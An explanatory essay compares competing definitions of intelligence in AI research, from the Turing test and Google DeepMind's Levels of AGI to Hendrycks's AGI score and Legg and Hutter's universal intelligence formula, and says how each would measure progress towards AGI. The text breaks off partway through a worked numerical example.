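# Competing definitions of intelligence in AI research and how each would measure progress towards AGI

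## What a definition of intelligence has to do

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have no agreed definition of intelligence, and neither do psychologists. When two dozen prominent psychologists defined it in 1986, no two definitions quite matched. The disagreement has practical effects in AI because a researcher's definition determines what they measure, and so whether they count a new system as a step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI at least as general as a human.

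In 1997 IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it could not learn to do anything else. Whether it was intelligent depends on which of the field's founders one follows. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) contrasts two of them. Marvin Minsky wanted machines that perform tasks which would require intelligence if people did them, and Deep Blue met that standard. John McCarthy's goal, in a later paraphrase, was machines that do tasks they have never seen and that nobody has prepared them for, and Deep Blue made no progress towards that goal.

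Before 1997, many researchers expected the two standards to coincide. The psychologist Allen Newell wrote in 1973 that chess involves planning, evaluation and several varieties of learning, so a machine that mastered chess would presumably need all of them. Human players do use these abilities, but Deep Blue did without most of them. It searched ahead through the possible moves, assuming the best reply from each side. Neither the machine nor what its builders learned from making it carried over to much beyond similar board games. Chollet explains that nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have acquired the skill with a general ability that could have acquired other skills too, whereas a program's skill may come straight from its programmers.

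Some observers object that critics change the standard for intelligence once a machine meets it. The writer Pamela McCorduck complained that each time somebody got a computer to do something clever, critics said it was not thinking. Chollet replies that the critics had a point, because these achievements showed the intelligence of the engineers rather than the computers. His reply assumes that intelligence lies in acquiring skills rather than having them, which is the point in dispute.

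### The basic terms

An agent is anything that receives information from an environment and acts on it, such as a person, a robot or a chess program. Deep Blue's environment was the board and its opponent. The objective is the standard by which an agent's results count as better or worse. Deep Blue's programmers gave it the objective of winning, but an agent may also have objectives of its own. The context in which an agent decides consists of its environment, the information it has, and its limits of time, memory and energy. A chess program given one second per move is in a different context from the same program given three minutes, and may well choose different moves.

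Skill is how well an agent performs a task, and the capacity to gain skill is how readily it becomes good at a task it could not do before. Deep Blue was very good at chess but had no capacity to gain new skills, while a newborn child has almost no skills but a great capacity to learn. A tournament is enough to measure skill at chess, but measuring the capacity to gain skill requires a task that is new to both the agent and its builders, and a record of how much practice and prior knowledge went into the result.

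Most AI testing relies on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. Chollet credits benchmarks with much of the field's progress, since everyone faces the same test and can easily repeat it. But developers can optimise for the score itself. Models that win contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website, are often too specialised to use on the real problem behind the contest.

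Researchers also disagree about what AGI means, because "general" can mean several things. OpenAI's charter compares machines with people at "economically valuable work", while Google DeepMind's definition refers to "most cognitive tasks", a difference that *Pathways to AGI* (2026) treats as partly political. Paid work is only some of what people use their minds for, so a system could meet one definition and not the other. Google DeepMind researchers have since proposed, in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a taxonomy of the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should be able to match. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) faults most of the popular definitions. It argues that no system with finite resources could meet one of them, which requires human-level performance over a wide range of tasks. It recommends measuring how fast a system adapts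 to new tasks instead, so definitions of AGI also differ over whether to measure skill or the capacity to gain it.

### How to judge a definition

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Pei Wang distinguishes two kinds of definition that people often confuse. A dictionary definition describes how people use a word, while a working definition prescribes a use and, in AI, sets the goal of a research project. Wang adds that everyone who builds AI has a working definition, even those who think defining intelligence is a waste of time, and that they reveal it through their choice of goals and tests.

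In 1950 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave the standard account of the method behind working definitions, which he called "explication". A scientist takes a vague everyday concept and replaces it with a more exact one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives the example of "planet", which the International Astronomical Union defined in 2006 as a body that orbits the Sun, has enough mass to be nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto lost its status and the other eight planets kept theirs. Astronomers had chosen a boundary that suited their work, rather than discovered that Pluto was never a planet. For the same reason, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* stresses, no explication is "correct", though one can be more useful than another for some purpose.

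Carnap named four criteria for a useful definition: similarity to ordinary use, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Wang applied them to intelligence, and Chen used them in *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) to look for a definition that would allow a fair comparison between people and machines.

Similarity means that the new concept should fit most of the cases in which people used the old one. Carnap allowed large departures when they helped science, as when zoologists stopped counting whales as fish. Wang requires a definition of intelligence to include ordinary human beings, since the word began as a name for a human capability. The definition must not depend on traits that only humans have, because that would rule out animal and machine intelligence from the start. It also must not be so broad that it includes a program for sorting lists.

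An exact definition of intelligence can't rely on other vague words, such as "mind" or "thinking", unless those are defined first. Chen adds that a term must mean the same thing for people and machines, which "memory" does not, since an engineer can add memory to a computer but not to a person. Using a formula doesn't guarantee exactness. Wang notes that the axioms of probability are precise, yet people still argue over how to apply them.

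Carnap judged a concept's fruitfulness by how many general laws it helps scientists state. With temperature, his model case, people moved from "warm" to "warmer" to a number of degrees, and that number appeared in many laws of physics. But he also knew that researchers had eventually dropped some psychological quantities, despite having exact tests for them, because the numbers were connected with nothing else. The same could happen to any benchmark score. For Wang, a definition is fruitful if builders can use it to decide which features of the human mind to reproduce and which to leave out. Chen checks whether researchers can run the test with reasonable resources, and whether a system that does better on the test also does better in similar situations outside it.

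Simplicity comes last, and decides only between definitions that are otherwise about equal.

All four criteria are matters of degree, and they can conflict. In Chen's example, defining intelligence as the speed of solving a thousand equations would be simple and exact, but hardly anyone would recognise that speed as intelligence. Wang concedes that each researcher weighs the criteria subjectively. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about Deep Blue and accept all four criteria, yet disagree about whether it is intelligent.

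The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that replacing an everyday concept with a scientific one changes the subject and leaves the original problem unsolved. Carnap answered that many such problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language and disappear once someone states them precisely. Strawson's objection still has some force in AI. If a company defines intelligence as a score and its system reaches that score, people who wanted to know whether the machine is intelligent in their own sense of the word still don't have an answer. The similarity criterion is the main protection against this, but it is also the hardest to apply because the everyday concept is vague.

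### Six definitions compared

Chen puts six existing definitions through the four criteria. The table gives the main points on each side.

| Intelligence as | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| What IQ tests measure | Easy to test, and in people the scores go with school achievement | A machine can score well and do badly elsewhere; infants and animals cannot take the test |
| Solving complex problems | Close to how AI researchers already measure progress | "Complex" has no exact meaning that holds for every solver |
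| Optimising rewards | Simple, and productive in machine learning by trial and error | Nobody can compare a person's inner rewards with a machine's |
| Adapting to the environment | Among the closest to expert consensus | Bacteria adapt too, and nobody can test every environment |
| Learning efficiently | Directs attention to how a system comes by its results | Children learn better than adults, so intelligence would fall with age |
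| Predicting | Easy to check against what happens | Someone who foresees rain and leaves the umbrella at home would rate as highly as someone who takes it |

Some of these verdicts are questionable. The objection about bacteria relies on the intuition that they have no intelligence, so it won't persuade a biologist who thinks they have a little. Chen also marks down learning efficiency because, Chen says, it assumes unlimited data and computing power. But Chollet, whom Chen cites for this, holds nearly the opposite view. He argues that unlimited data lets a developer give a system skill in a way that hides how well the system learns.

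Chen's own proposal, the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from those predictions. It covers quick reactions to events and slower predictions that an agent makes unprompted. It also adds "gainability", the ability to think of possible actions and judge which outcome is worth having.

Chen concludes that the AI agents now in wide business use are not intelligent by this definition, because they don't make predictions unprompted and have no benefit of their own to pursue. Chen argues this without testing any system. Chen also treats AI as a model with a single task, such as labelling images, which poorly describes the general-purpose agents of 2026.

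### What researchers agree on

The various definitions of intelligence have a good deal in common. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers some 70 of them from dictionaries, professional bodies, psychologists and AI researchers. Three features recur: intelligence belongs to an individual agent interacting with an environment, it relates to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent can adapt to different goals and environments. Legg and Hutter combined these in one definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ..." They had also turned this definition into a formal measure. Deep Blue would rank very low on it because it has only one goal in one environment.

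The summary sentence omits learning, which Legg and Hutter consider implicit because an agent that could not learn would fail in most environments. Other elements are lost entirely, such as the best use of limited resources, including time, in the inventor Ray Kurzweil's definition. The collection therefore supports the claim that most definitions overlap more strongly than the claim that one sentence can replace them all.

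A more recent survey, *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025), collected 303 complete responses between November 2024 and January 2025 from researchers in language processing, machine learning, neuroscience, linguistics and other fields. Respondents saw ten criteria of intelligence, each with a short definition, and marked those relevant to their own use of the word. Generalization, meaning success with new types of data and situations, came first with 86%, followed by adaptability and reasoning with 83% each. Only 55% chose goal achievement, which is central to Legg and Hutter's definition, and 23% chose having a body in a physical environment. The choices barely differed by field, occupation or career stage.

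Of the respondents, 29% agreed that current systems based on large language models (programs that learn from huge quantities of text, like those behind ChatGPT) are intelligent, and about 40% expected future systems of a similar kind to be. Opinion on current systems varied with career stage: about 56% of students called them intelligent, while about 77% of senior researchers disagreed. For each of the three leading criteria, more than half of all respondents thought the systems were lacking. 62% believed that no existing test measures intelligence adequately. Tests of generalization were the most popular option, with 37% support.

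These figures need some care because the respondents volunteered and most were academics in Europe and North America. They had to answer yes or no on criteria that many regard as matters of degree. Their answers also concern the systems of early 2025, so the 29% does not show what researchers think of the much stronger models of late 2026. The ranking of criteria should stay relevant for longer, although respondents who ticked "generalization" may have meant different things by it.

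The main accounts of intelligence differ in how they make the term precise. On the behavioural account, observers should judge intelligence by what a system does, regardless of how it works inside. Legg and Hutter's formal measure, universal intelligence, is the reward an agent can expect, summed over all computable environments, with more weight given to simpler ones. On the objective-and-context account, intelligence is the quality of adaptive decisions, and it has no definite meaning until someone states the objective and the context. Wang's definition, "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", is close to this account. On the navigational account, intelligence is competence at moving through a space of possible states towards those a system needs or prefers, fundamentally those that keep it alive. Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how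 much new skill a system gains relative to the prior knowledge and experience it uses.

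## Intelligence as observable behaviour

People judge one another's intelligence by behaviour because they cannot observe understanding directly. The behavioural account lets researchers apply the same standard to machines without first agreeing on how minds work.

### The imitation game

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, each trying to pass for the human. The machine passes the test if interrogators cannot reliably pick out the person. Because interrogators may raise any subject, Turing expected that a machine would have to imitate people in "almost any one of the fields of human endeavor". He suggested that if a machine managed this, nobody would have grounds for calling the person intelligent but not the machine.

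In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen report the first passes of the three-party test. They announced the main result in March 2025 and later added a longer version of the test. In the original version, 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers each played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as human witness. The interrogator conversed with a human and a language model side by side and had five minutes to decide which was human.

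Some of the language models received only minimal instructions, which told them that they were in a Turing test and gave some background facts. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. To check that interrogators were paying attention, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The longer version had 205 online participants and fifteen-minute conversations, with GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had retired. The table gives the share of rounds in which the interrogator took the machine for the human.

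| System | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Online workers, 5 minutes | Online workers, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal instructions | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4.5, minimal instructions | 28% | 42% | – |
| GPT-4o, minimal instructions | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

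Interrogators would pick a machine they couldn't tell from a person as the human about 50% of the time. Random guessing would produce the same figure, but the interrogators in this study rejected ELIZA about three times in four. GPT-4.5 with its persona scored 73% across the two groups that had five-minute conversations, so interrogators usually picked it as the human over the real person. Jones and Bergen explain that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of a human, and that the model fitted this idea better than many people did.

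Passing the Turing test is weaker evidence of intelligence than Turing expected. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some of their most accurate verdicts came from noticing that a witness didn't know something, because machines tend to know too much. The persona gave GPT-4.5 no new knowledge or reasoning ability, yet it raised the model's score from 36% to 73%. Jones and Bergen maintain that the models did pass, since every AI system needs some kind of instructions, but they suggest that the test now measures humanlikeness more than intelligence. Bergen adds, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, that the models can appear human but are less able to work out how to do so.

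None of this refutes the behavioural account, because a few minutes of chat are a small sample of what a system can do, and anyone judging by behaviour can collect a larger one.

### The argument from how people judge each other

In a February 2026 *Nature* comment, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen concluded that current language models already have general intelligence by the standards that people apply to one another. (Chen and Bergen are not the researchers of the same names mentioned earlier.) They started from an informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", which the philosophy website Daily Nous quotes in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*.

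They begin by dropping requirements that no person meets. Erika Johnson, who described the argument for their university, lists four things general intelligence does not need: perfection, mastery of every task, a humanlike way of working, and superhuman abilities. Experts make mistakes even in their own field, and no human can control eight arms independently as an octopus can, but we still consider people generally intelligent.

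The four professors then sort the evidence into three tiers, reasoning that no single test is decisive but evidence accumulates. The lowest tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The middle tier is expert performance, such as gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest tier is revolutionary scientific discoveries. In February 2026 they judged that the best models had reached the first two tiers. They argued that the third cannot be a requirement for general intelligence because hardly any human reaches it.

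Much of the comment answers objections. Some critics say that language models have no model of the world, but the four reply that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed. They acknowledge that models state falsehoods with confidence, but note that people also have false memories and cognitive biases. Models usually act only when given a task, but the four argue that the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers any question correctly when asked, would be intelligent despite the same limitation. They consider a body inessential because people would credit a disembodied alien with intelligence if it talked to them by radio. They also argue that it doesn't matter that a model needs far more data than a child to learn the same thing, because a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one year.

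Philosophers who commented at Daily Nous found several of these answers too quick. Daniel Story noticed that the four define general intelligence by what humans can do, but dismiss the demand for physical skills as biased towards humans. An alien without a body might be intelligent, he wrote, but it would not have general intelligence as they define it. Another commenter doubted the comparison between human and machine errors, because a philosophy professor can usually say where their knowledge runs out, whereas a language model's errors are hard to predict. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the comment, objects that the four shift from discussing general intelligence to discussing AGI, which may not be the same thing.

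On the behavioural account, intelligence is what a system can do now, so two chess masters who play equally well are equally intelligent, even if one took ten years to reach that level and the other took one. Chollet would rate the second far higher, for gaining the same skill from less experience. Further chess tests would not settle the disagreement, because both sides already accept that the two play equally well.

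Olympiad medals and PhD-level answers show that a system does well on many hard tasks, but not that it can do "almost all" the tasks a human can, as the definition requires. Those include easy tasks that nobody thinks to test. Checking whether a system meets the definition requires a list of human abilities and a standard for each, which several research groups have tried to provide.

### Levels of AGI

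In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and other researchers at Google DeepMind proposed the Levels of AGI scheme. Morris told Scientific American, in *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, that how AI systems achieve their results is an important scientific question, but the scheme deliberately grades only what they can do. It separates performance from generality, two properties that the word "general" tends to blur. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes the definitions: performance is how a system compares with humans on a given task, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level of performance.

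The scheme has six levels of performance, starting from "No AI". An "Emerging" system equals or slightly exceeds an unskilled human. The higher levels compare systems with skilled adults, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) set out in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. A "Competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" system reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is a Virtuoso narrow AI. A Competent AGI would need to match the median skilled adult on most tasks, and the language models of 2023 and 2024 reached only Emerging AGI.

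Under this scheme, Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov was an advance in performance but not in generality. Because a new system can improve one without the other, progress towards AGI has to be measured separately for each.

However, the scheme omits the hardest part of the measurement. Scientific American points out that it does not specify which tasks to use, how many tasks separate a general system from a narrow one, or how to establish human levels of skill. Two researchers could therefore assign the same model different levels by choosing different tasks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also object to treating generality as either present or absent, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). They propose five degrees, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered.

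### A score based on human ability tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does name the tasks. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of ...", and takes its list of abilities from psychology. For over a century, psychologists have given people large collections of mental tests and used factor analysis, a statistical method, to find which results rise and fall together. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory arranges the resulting abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and many narrow abilities below those. Most major intelligence tests given to individuals now follow this theory to some degree.

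Hendrycks and colleagues derive ten domains from the theory and give each a weight of 10%. Within a domain, they divide the ten points among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has two points for deduction, four for induction, two for working out what other people believe, one for planning and one for adaptation. One adaptation task is a card-sorting test in which the test-taker must infer the unstated rule from hearing "right" or "wrong" after each card. GPT-5 earned 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 7 points in this domain, and GPT-4 earned none. The AGI score is the sum over the ten domains.

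| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | None |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | None |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Half of induction, and adaptation |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Sounds, and most work with images |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Avoiding invented facts, and some fluency |
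| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Visual reasoning, and parts of the rest |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds, rhythm, music, and some of its own speech |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | All but reading, writing and arithmetic |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** | |

GPT-5 scored thirty points higher than GPT-4. Ten points came from seeing and hearing, which GPT-4 could not do, and thirteen from mathematics and reasoning. GPT-5 gained nothing in long-term memory storage, the ability to learn something new and keep it. A person with ordinary memory can summarise a story a friend told them yesterday, but neither model kept anything from one conversation to the next.

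Users may not notice such a gap, because developers work around it. A model can read an entire set of documents at the start of each conversation, using working memory in place of long-term memory. It can also search the web for facts it recalls unreliably. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and chose tests meant to expose them. This departs slightly from a purely behavioural standard, which would count a correct answer the same whether it came from memory or a search engine. Their reason still concerns behaviour, because they expect the workarounds to fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience.

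The score put GPT-5 a little over halfway to AGI, while a few months later the four professors argued in *Nature* that AGI had already arrived with models of about the same generation. The difference comes mainly from how each treats uneven ability. No domain can contribute more than ten points to the score, so a model that knows far more than any educated adult gets no extra points to offset a lack of memory. The professors let strong evidence in some areas support a verdict on the whole. David Duffy, a commenter at Daily Nous, offered a comparison that supports their view. People do not usually say that neurological patients who cannot form new memories have lost their general intelligence. But such a patient would struggle in most jobs, and Hendrycks and colleagues have that kind of handicap in mind when they say that the models have "amnesia".

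Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the tests are in English and leave out physical skills, and that equal weights are only one reasonable choice. They warn that a system could score 90% with no long-term memory, and recommend publishing all ten results alongside the total. This raises the question of whether the results can sensibly be combined into one number. Anyone may do the grading, so different graders can give different scores. The project's website gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so 57% is the score of a 2025 model rather than of the stronger systems that followed.

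### DeepMind's cognitive framework

Google DeepMind returned to the problem in March 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. Its authors include Morris, who also worked on Levels of AGI, and Shane Legg, who co-wrote the formal measure of universal intelligence. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, they start from psychological research on human abilities, but they compare machines with people differently.

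According to a machine-written summary by Endigest, which condenses engineering articles, the framework lists ten abilities: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking), executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Evaluators test an AI system on tasks for each ability. They then give the same tasks to a demographically representative sample of people and locate the system's result within the range of human results.

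This framework supplies much of what Levels of AGI lacked, including a list of abilities and a way to find the human level for each. It also compares systems with a representative sample of people, which would include those with no particular skill at the task, whereas the upper levels in Levels of AGI refer to skilled adults and the AGI score refers to a well-educated adult. A system could therefore reach the 50th percentile in the new framework and still fall short of "Competent" in Levels of AGI.

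In March 2026 the framework was still a plan for measuring AGI, without a finished set of tests. Google announced it together with a Kaggle contest to build the evaluations, with $200,000 in prizes.

### Block's lookup table

All these schemes take good performance as a sign of intelligence. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine to show that something can perform well without being intelligent. Its memory holds a table with a suitable reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length. When somebody types a message, the machine finds the conversation so far in the table and prints the stored reply. It would pass a Turing test of that length, but it only looks things up, and any intelligence in its replies belongs to the people who wrote them.

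Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, calculates how large the table would be. Take a vocabulary of 10,000 words and conversations 100 words long. There are 10,000 choices for each word, so the number of possible conversations is

10,000¹⁰⁰ = (10⁴)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰.

Picking one word out of 10,000 takes about 13 bits, so a stored reply of 100 words takes about 1,300 bits, and the whole table about 10⁴⁰³ bits. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even at one bit per atom, the table would need about 10³²³ universes. A table for conversations of just 20 words would still need 10⁸⁰ entries, one for every atom. Most strings of words are nonsense and the builders could leave them out, but even if only ten words made sense at each point, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible conversations of 100 words.

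Defenders of the behavioural account reply that no such machine could exist. Any real machine has limited storage, so if it can hold a good conversation on any subject, it must be working out most of its replies from something much smaller than a list of them. Behaviour is then good evidence of intelligence, but only because resources are limited.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, who used Block's table to object to the *Nature* argument at Daily Nous, considers the table's size irrelevant. Block's conceptual point was that an unintelligent system could in principle produce the right behaviour, so intelligence cannot simply be that behaviour. This leaves open how large such a system has to be. Maudlin thinks language models show that it need not fill the universe, since they generally give good replies without being intelligent. He also denies that it is bias to judge people and machines differently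 on the same evidence. Shoppers recognise fruit at a glance, but they would be right to look harder if they knew that someone had been filling the shop with imitations.

Maudlin is right that the table refutes the view that intelligence is nothing more than behaviour. It is a much weaker objection to the view that behaviour is good evidence of intelligence, which is all that a test needs. His claim about language models assumes that they are unintelligent, which is what he would have to show. But his shop analogy does point to a weakness in the appeal to limited resources. No machine can store every conversation, which rules out Block's machine, but a machine can store a great many, and a language model trained on much of the internet may have been trained on the questions in a particular test. The limit on storage therefore doesn't show how much of a real system's performance comes from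 memory.

### Can a definition separate memorising from computing?

Choi's definition is an attempt to draw this line. It compares how many different things a system can produce with how much information it takes to specify the system:

intelligence density = log *N* / *C*

Here *C* is the length in bits of the system's full description, including its program and stored data. *N* is the number of independent outputs it can give in response to different inputs. Two outputs are independent if knowing one does not allow a shorter description of the other, so rewording the same answer does not increase *N*.

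For Block's table, log *N* is about 1,300 and *C* is about 10⁴⁰³, so the density is practically zero. For the school method of multiplication, Choi estimates that the single-digit times table and the carrying rules take about 800 bits. There are about 10²ⁿ pairs of *n*-digit numbers, so log *N* is about 6.6*n* and the density is 6.6*n*/800. The method stays the same size however long the numbers get, so the density grows without limit. Choi says that a system "knows" a subject when the number of its outputs keeps growing while its description stays fixed, and that it memorises when the description has to grow with the number of outputs.

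This separates a pure lookup table from a general method. It also means that two systems can give identical answers on every question up to some size and still receive different verdicts. Choi's example is an electronic circuit that adds numbers of a fixed length. It makes no mistakes, but longer numbers need a bigger circuit, so it computes addition without knowing it. The verdict depends on *C*, which an observer cannot determine from the answers alone, so Choi has in effect added a fact about the inside of the system to a definition based on its outputs.

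For real systems, Choi proposes a test that uses behaviour alone. An interrogator asks questions well beyond anything the system could plausibly have stored, and checks whether each step of the answer follows from the previous one by a regular rule. Such questions are easy to find in multiplication, because the interrogator can always pick longer numbers. Language has no equivalent of the number of digits, so Choi uses the number of words generated (strictly, tokens, which can be parts of words), but concedes that nobody can say beforehand how many are needed to explain quantum entanglement, for example. The interrogator has to read the answer afterwards and judge whether it is coherent.

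Choi's definition is least helpful on the most actively disputed question about language models, which is how much of a benchmark score comes from memory. Choi counts a finished model among the systems that know because it has a fixed size and can keep generating text. But a model that worked out every answer and a model that had memorised half of a benchmark would both qualify on those grounds. The definition also does not require outputs to be correct, which Choi treats as a separate question. It therefore supports the reply to Block in principle, by showing how a compact system that covers an unlimited subject differs from a table, but it cannot be used to estimate memory's share of a particular score. To estimate that share, testers need questions that the system has not seen. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording test items or substituting similar ones, and a sharp fall in the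 score would suggest memorisation.

### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle's 1980 objection applies even to a machine that has memorised nothing. He imagined a person who speaks only English, alone in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the person follows the rules to produce answers that a native speaker might have given. Searle concluded that the person does not understand Chinese, and that a computer running a program understands no more than the person does.

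A common reply is that the room as a whole understands Chinese, even though the person in it doesn't. Choi looks at the rulebook instead. Chinese speakers can ask the room to multiply any two numbers, and no finite book can list all the answers, so the book must contain general methods. Choi concludes that the room's competence is real wherever there is a definite standard of correctness. Choi also proposes a different way of thinking about Searle's further premise that meaning requires more than the arrangement of symbols, but does not claim to have refuted it.

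Searle's objection bears on intelligence only for those who think intelligence requires understanding in his sense. Someone who holds the behavioural account can grant that the room understands nothing and still call it intelligent because it answers well. The four professors go further and say that a system has a model of the world if it can answer questions about what would happen in other circumstances. The philosopher Ali Hasan pointed out at Daily Nous that Searle's room could answer such questions too, so their reply assumes what Searle denied.

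## Intelligence as goal achievement across all environments

The AGI score and DeepMind's cognitive framework both begin with a list of human abilities. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a measure without such a list, so they could compare a person with a fly, a robot or a chatbot. They defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ..." and gave each part of the definition a mathematical form. The "wide range" became every environment that a computer could simulate.

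### From a sentence to a formula

On each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as it can, but what earns a reward differs between environments. Researchers test animals in much the same way, using rewards because they can't explain the task to the animal.

In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins each round and rewards the agent for correctly guessing how many will land heads. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

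The agent, written π, is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action. The environment, μ, is a similar rule that gives the next observation and reward. Either rule may involve chance.

V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ over an unlimited number of rounds. Legg and Hutter include only environments where the total reward can never exceed 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the coin game gives a reward of 1/2 for a correct guess in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. An agent that always guesses one head can expect a total of 0.5, and an agent that always guesses no heads can expect 0.25. Because the rewards shrink, an agent that is slow to find the best guess loses reward it can never recover, so learning quickly raises V.

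K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A typical random string of the same length has no program much shorter than itself. Each environment has a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit in the shortest program halves the weight.

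The agent's universal intelligence is the weighted sum of V over all computable environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The weights add up to no more than 1, so the score also lies between 0 and 1.

### Why simpler environments weigh more

Legg and Hutter could not give all environments equal weight, because there are infinitely many. They give simple ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. IQ tests rely on the same principle. Most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. If simple environments get more weight, agents that expect simple patterns will do better on average. The unequal weights are also Legg and Hutter's answer to the no-free-lunch theorems, which assume that all environments are equally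 likely.

A complex environment is not necessarily difficult. An environment with an intricate structure is still very easy if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

Under this measure, simple agents rank in a sensible order. An agent that acts at random scores low. An agent that records which action has earned the best rewards after each observation scores higher. One that remembers the last two rounds scores higher still, because it can discover, for example, that an environment rewards alternating between two actions. Deep Blue, which can only play chess, scores below the simpler of these two learning agents.

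AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had designed earlier, gets the top score. It considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run it. Legg and Hutter did not know how people would score, and thought that humans might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the brain specialises in processing human senses. We therefore can't use a machine's score to tell whether it is as general as a human until somebody measures humans on the same scale.

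### Only performance counts

The formula does not depend on how an agent works, so the agent could be a neural network, a person pressing keys or Block's lookup table. Legg and Hutter accept that a gigantic table would be intelligent if it performed well across so many environments. Leike and Hutter later proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that a finite table can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. The table would store what AIXI would do in every situation that could arise up to some round, chosen late enough that the remaining rounds would hardly affect the total. But nobody has a way to fill in the table, because AIXI's choices are not computable.

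Legg and Hutter answer Searle's Chinese room in the same way. If understanding improves performance, their measure already reflects it, and if it makes no difference, it is irrelevant to their purpose. They also leave out the computing time, memory and energy an agent uses. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would consider it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

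### A worked example

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so K has no definite value until someone chooses a reference machine, a general-purpose computer with its own programming language. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) gives the example of a machine that resembles Lisp, a language built around lists. On that machine, environments that lists describe compactly would have short programs and therefore large weights. A machine resembling Prolog, a language of logical rules, would give more weight to environments with a logical structure.

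Suppose there are only two environments, a guessing game and a maze. Agent A expects a reward of 0.9 in the guessing game and 0.1 in the maze, while agent B expects 0.6 and 0.9. On one reference machine the shortest program for the guessing game has 3 bits and the shortest for the maze has 10. The weights are 2⁻³ = 0.125 and 2⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098, which gives

Υ(A) = 0.125 × 0.9 + 0.00098 × 0.1 ≈ 0.1126

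Υ(B) = 0.125 × 0.6 + 0.00098 × 0.9 ≈ 0.0759

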